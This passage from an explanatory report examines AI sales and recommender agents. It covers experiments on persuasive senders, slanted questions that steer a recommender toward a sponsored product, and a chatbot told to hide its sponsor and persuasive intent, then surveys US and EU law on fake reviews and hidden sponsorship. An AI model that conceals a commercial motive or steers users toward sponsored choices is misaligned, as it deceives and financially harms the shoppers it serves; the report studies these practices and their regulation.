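The choice of model also matters a great deal. In MixTalk, where payoffs ran from −1 to 1, GPT-5-mini averaged 0.56 as a receiver and GPT-4.1-mini averaged −0.09 against the same senders. Across all five models, there is practically no relationship between skill as a sender and skill as a receiver. Mahmud and colleagues describe the two as largely inverse, which fits Kimi K2, one of the best senders and a weak receiver, and Gemini 3 Flash, which was the opposite. But GPT-4.1-mini came last in both roles. A buyer should therefore choose a model by testing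 how well it reads sales messages, because its skill at writing them is a poor guide.

A buyer's agent can also go wrong before it compares any products. In Li's simulated shop, a slanted question about the shopper's preferences led a recommender to choose the sponsored product, even though it had no information about the sponsorship. Li tested a safeguard that accepts a recommendation only if, given the shopper's answer, no other choice could be better by more than a small margin. After slanted questions, 16 of 40 recommendations passed, compared with 34 of 40 after neutral ones. When a recommendation failed, the program asked a neutral question, which removed nearly all of the loss.

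This worked no better than asking a neutral question at the start, so the safeguard is mainly useful to a buyer who doesn't control the first question. Li's results also suggest that an auditor should check whether a conversation explores the main trade-off between the products, because checking only the final recommendations would have missed the problem. The language model found nothing inconsistent in 20 of the slanted conversations, but it marked all 20 as failing to explore that trade-off.

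All of this assumes the agent works for the buyer. A shop that supplies the agent can give it the same instructions Salvi and colleagues gave their chatbot, and the buyer has no easy way to find out.

### What the law forbids

American and European rules are strictest about invented reviews. They are less clear about true reviews that a seller has selected, and they deal with hidden sponsorship mainly by requiring disclosure.

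| | Greedy sender showing true reviews | Fabricated review | Chatbot with a hidden sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|
| US rule on reviews | Allowed in advertising. Banned if a site hides negative reviews and implies that it shows most or all of them | Banned | Mostly outside the rule, unless the chatbot passes on false testimonials |
| US general ban on deceptive practices | May be illegal if the reviews are unrepresentative | Illegal if it misleads consumers | May be illegal if it misleads consumers |
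| EU consumer law | Banned if the seller misrepresents the reviews, and otherwise depends on whether the omission misleads | Banned | Seller must make the commercial purpose clear |
| EU AI Act | A simple fixed rule is probably not an "AI system" | Banned only if an AI system's deception is likely to cause significant harm | Banned only if the manipulation is likely to cause significant harm |

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, bans businesses from buying or selling fake reviews and from paying for reviews on the condition that they are positive or negative. Its *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024) took effect on October 21, 2024. A review is fake if the reviewer doesn't exist, never used the product or had a different experience from the one described. The ban therefore covers a review by an invented guest, whether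 a person or a language model wrote it. Courts can impose penalties of up to $53,088 per violation, according to the FTC's *2025 Fake Review Warning Template* (2025).

This rule mostly doesn't cover the greedy sender. FTC staff explain, in answers to businesses' questions, that the ban on suppressing reviews applies to the part of a website that collects and displays them. A company may pick its most flattering genuine reviews for an advertisement without breaking the rule, and a site may list all its five-star reviews first. Either practice could still violate Section 5 of the FTC Act, the general ban on unfair and deceptive practices, if it misleads consumers. But the FTC would have to argue this from the facts of the particular case, and consumers can't sue under the review rule.

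The rule also does little to protect a shopper using a chatbot with a hidden sponsor, because the chatbot's own praise is neither a customer's review nor a testimonial. FTC staff note that hiding an influencer's relationship with a brand could violate the FTC Act, and the same reasoning might apply to a chatbot that hides its sponsor.

Enforcement started slowly. When the FTC sent ten warning letters in December 2025, it had alleged a breach of the rule in only one case, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). The National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026) describes two more cases from the following spring. The makers of TruHeight, a supplement that supposedly helps children grow taller, allegedly rewarded customers for five-star reviews and had employees post fake ones. Premium Home Service allegedly posted fake five-star reviews for local repair businesses that did not exist.

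A much larger case followed in November 2026, when the fashion retailer Shein agreed to pay $100 million over allegations that it had misled customers about reviews, shipping times and the origin of its cotton. D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Shein to pay $100 million to settle Federal Trade Commission allegations*, reports that the order would prohibit Shein from suppressing negative reviews. Shein admitted no liability, and the settlement was still a proposal on December 3, according to Hooke (2026), in *Shopped at Shein?*. The payment covers all of the allegations, so it doesn't show how much a company would pay for suppressing reviews alone.

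The size of the penalties matters less than the chance of paying them. If a fake review earned a seller $100, the maximum penalty would make it unprofitable as long as the chance of paying exceeded about one in 530. Even that rate of enforcement may be hard to reach, because a language model can write thousands of reviews that readers can't tell from real ones.

The FTC has also become more lenient towards companies that supply the writing tools. In 2024 it banned Rytr, an AI writing service, from generating reviews for its customers. Mondaq reports that the FTC later set that order aside because it concluded that its complaint did not meet the legal requirements and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation. A seller who posts a fake review still breaks the rule, but the FTC now has to pursue individual sellers instead of stopping a service from generating the reviews.

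European consumer law goes further in restricting the selective publication of reviews. Since May 2022, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has banned traders from posting or commissioning fake reviews and from misrepresenting genuine ones to promote a product. The amending law's example of such manipulation is publishing only positive reviews and deleting negative ones. A trader who displays reviews must also explain whether and how it checks that they come from real customers.

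An agent who quotes one flattering review in a pitch is a harder case. The directive also bans omitting information that the average consumer needs, if the omission is likely to change their decision. It describes this consumer as reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect, which is closer to the sophisticated receiver than most people in the experiments were. A court that assumes customers know sellers choose their best reviews may conclude that the agent misled nobody.

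The directive requires traders who use a chatbot with a hidden sponsor to make their commercial purpose clear and to disclose payments for higher placement in search results. A shop could comply by labelling the sponsored products and continue to instruct its chatbot to promote them. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, more than half of shoppers still chose a promoted book under roughly these conditions.

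The EU AI Act addresses manipulation more directly. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the technique materially distorts people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

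The Act probably would not cover the greedy rule, because software that only carries out rules written by people does not count as an AI system. The tree-search sender would count as one because it learned from data how customers respond. It is less clear whether its choice of true reviews is a deceptive technique, for the same reasons that philosophers disagree about whether selection is manipulation.

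The eBook chatbot comes closer to meeting the conditions. The version instructed to conceal its persuasive intent raised the share of shoppers who chose a promoted book by 14 percentage points compared with neutral placement. But buying a somewhat less suitable book for $7 is hardly significant harm. The European Commission's guidelines on the ban, published in February 2025, include financial harm and distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion. A chatbot that used the same methods to sell a ruinous investment could therefore fall under the ban. It would be much harder to prohibit one that cost each of a million shoppers a dollar.
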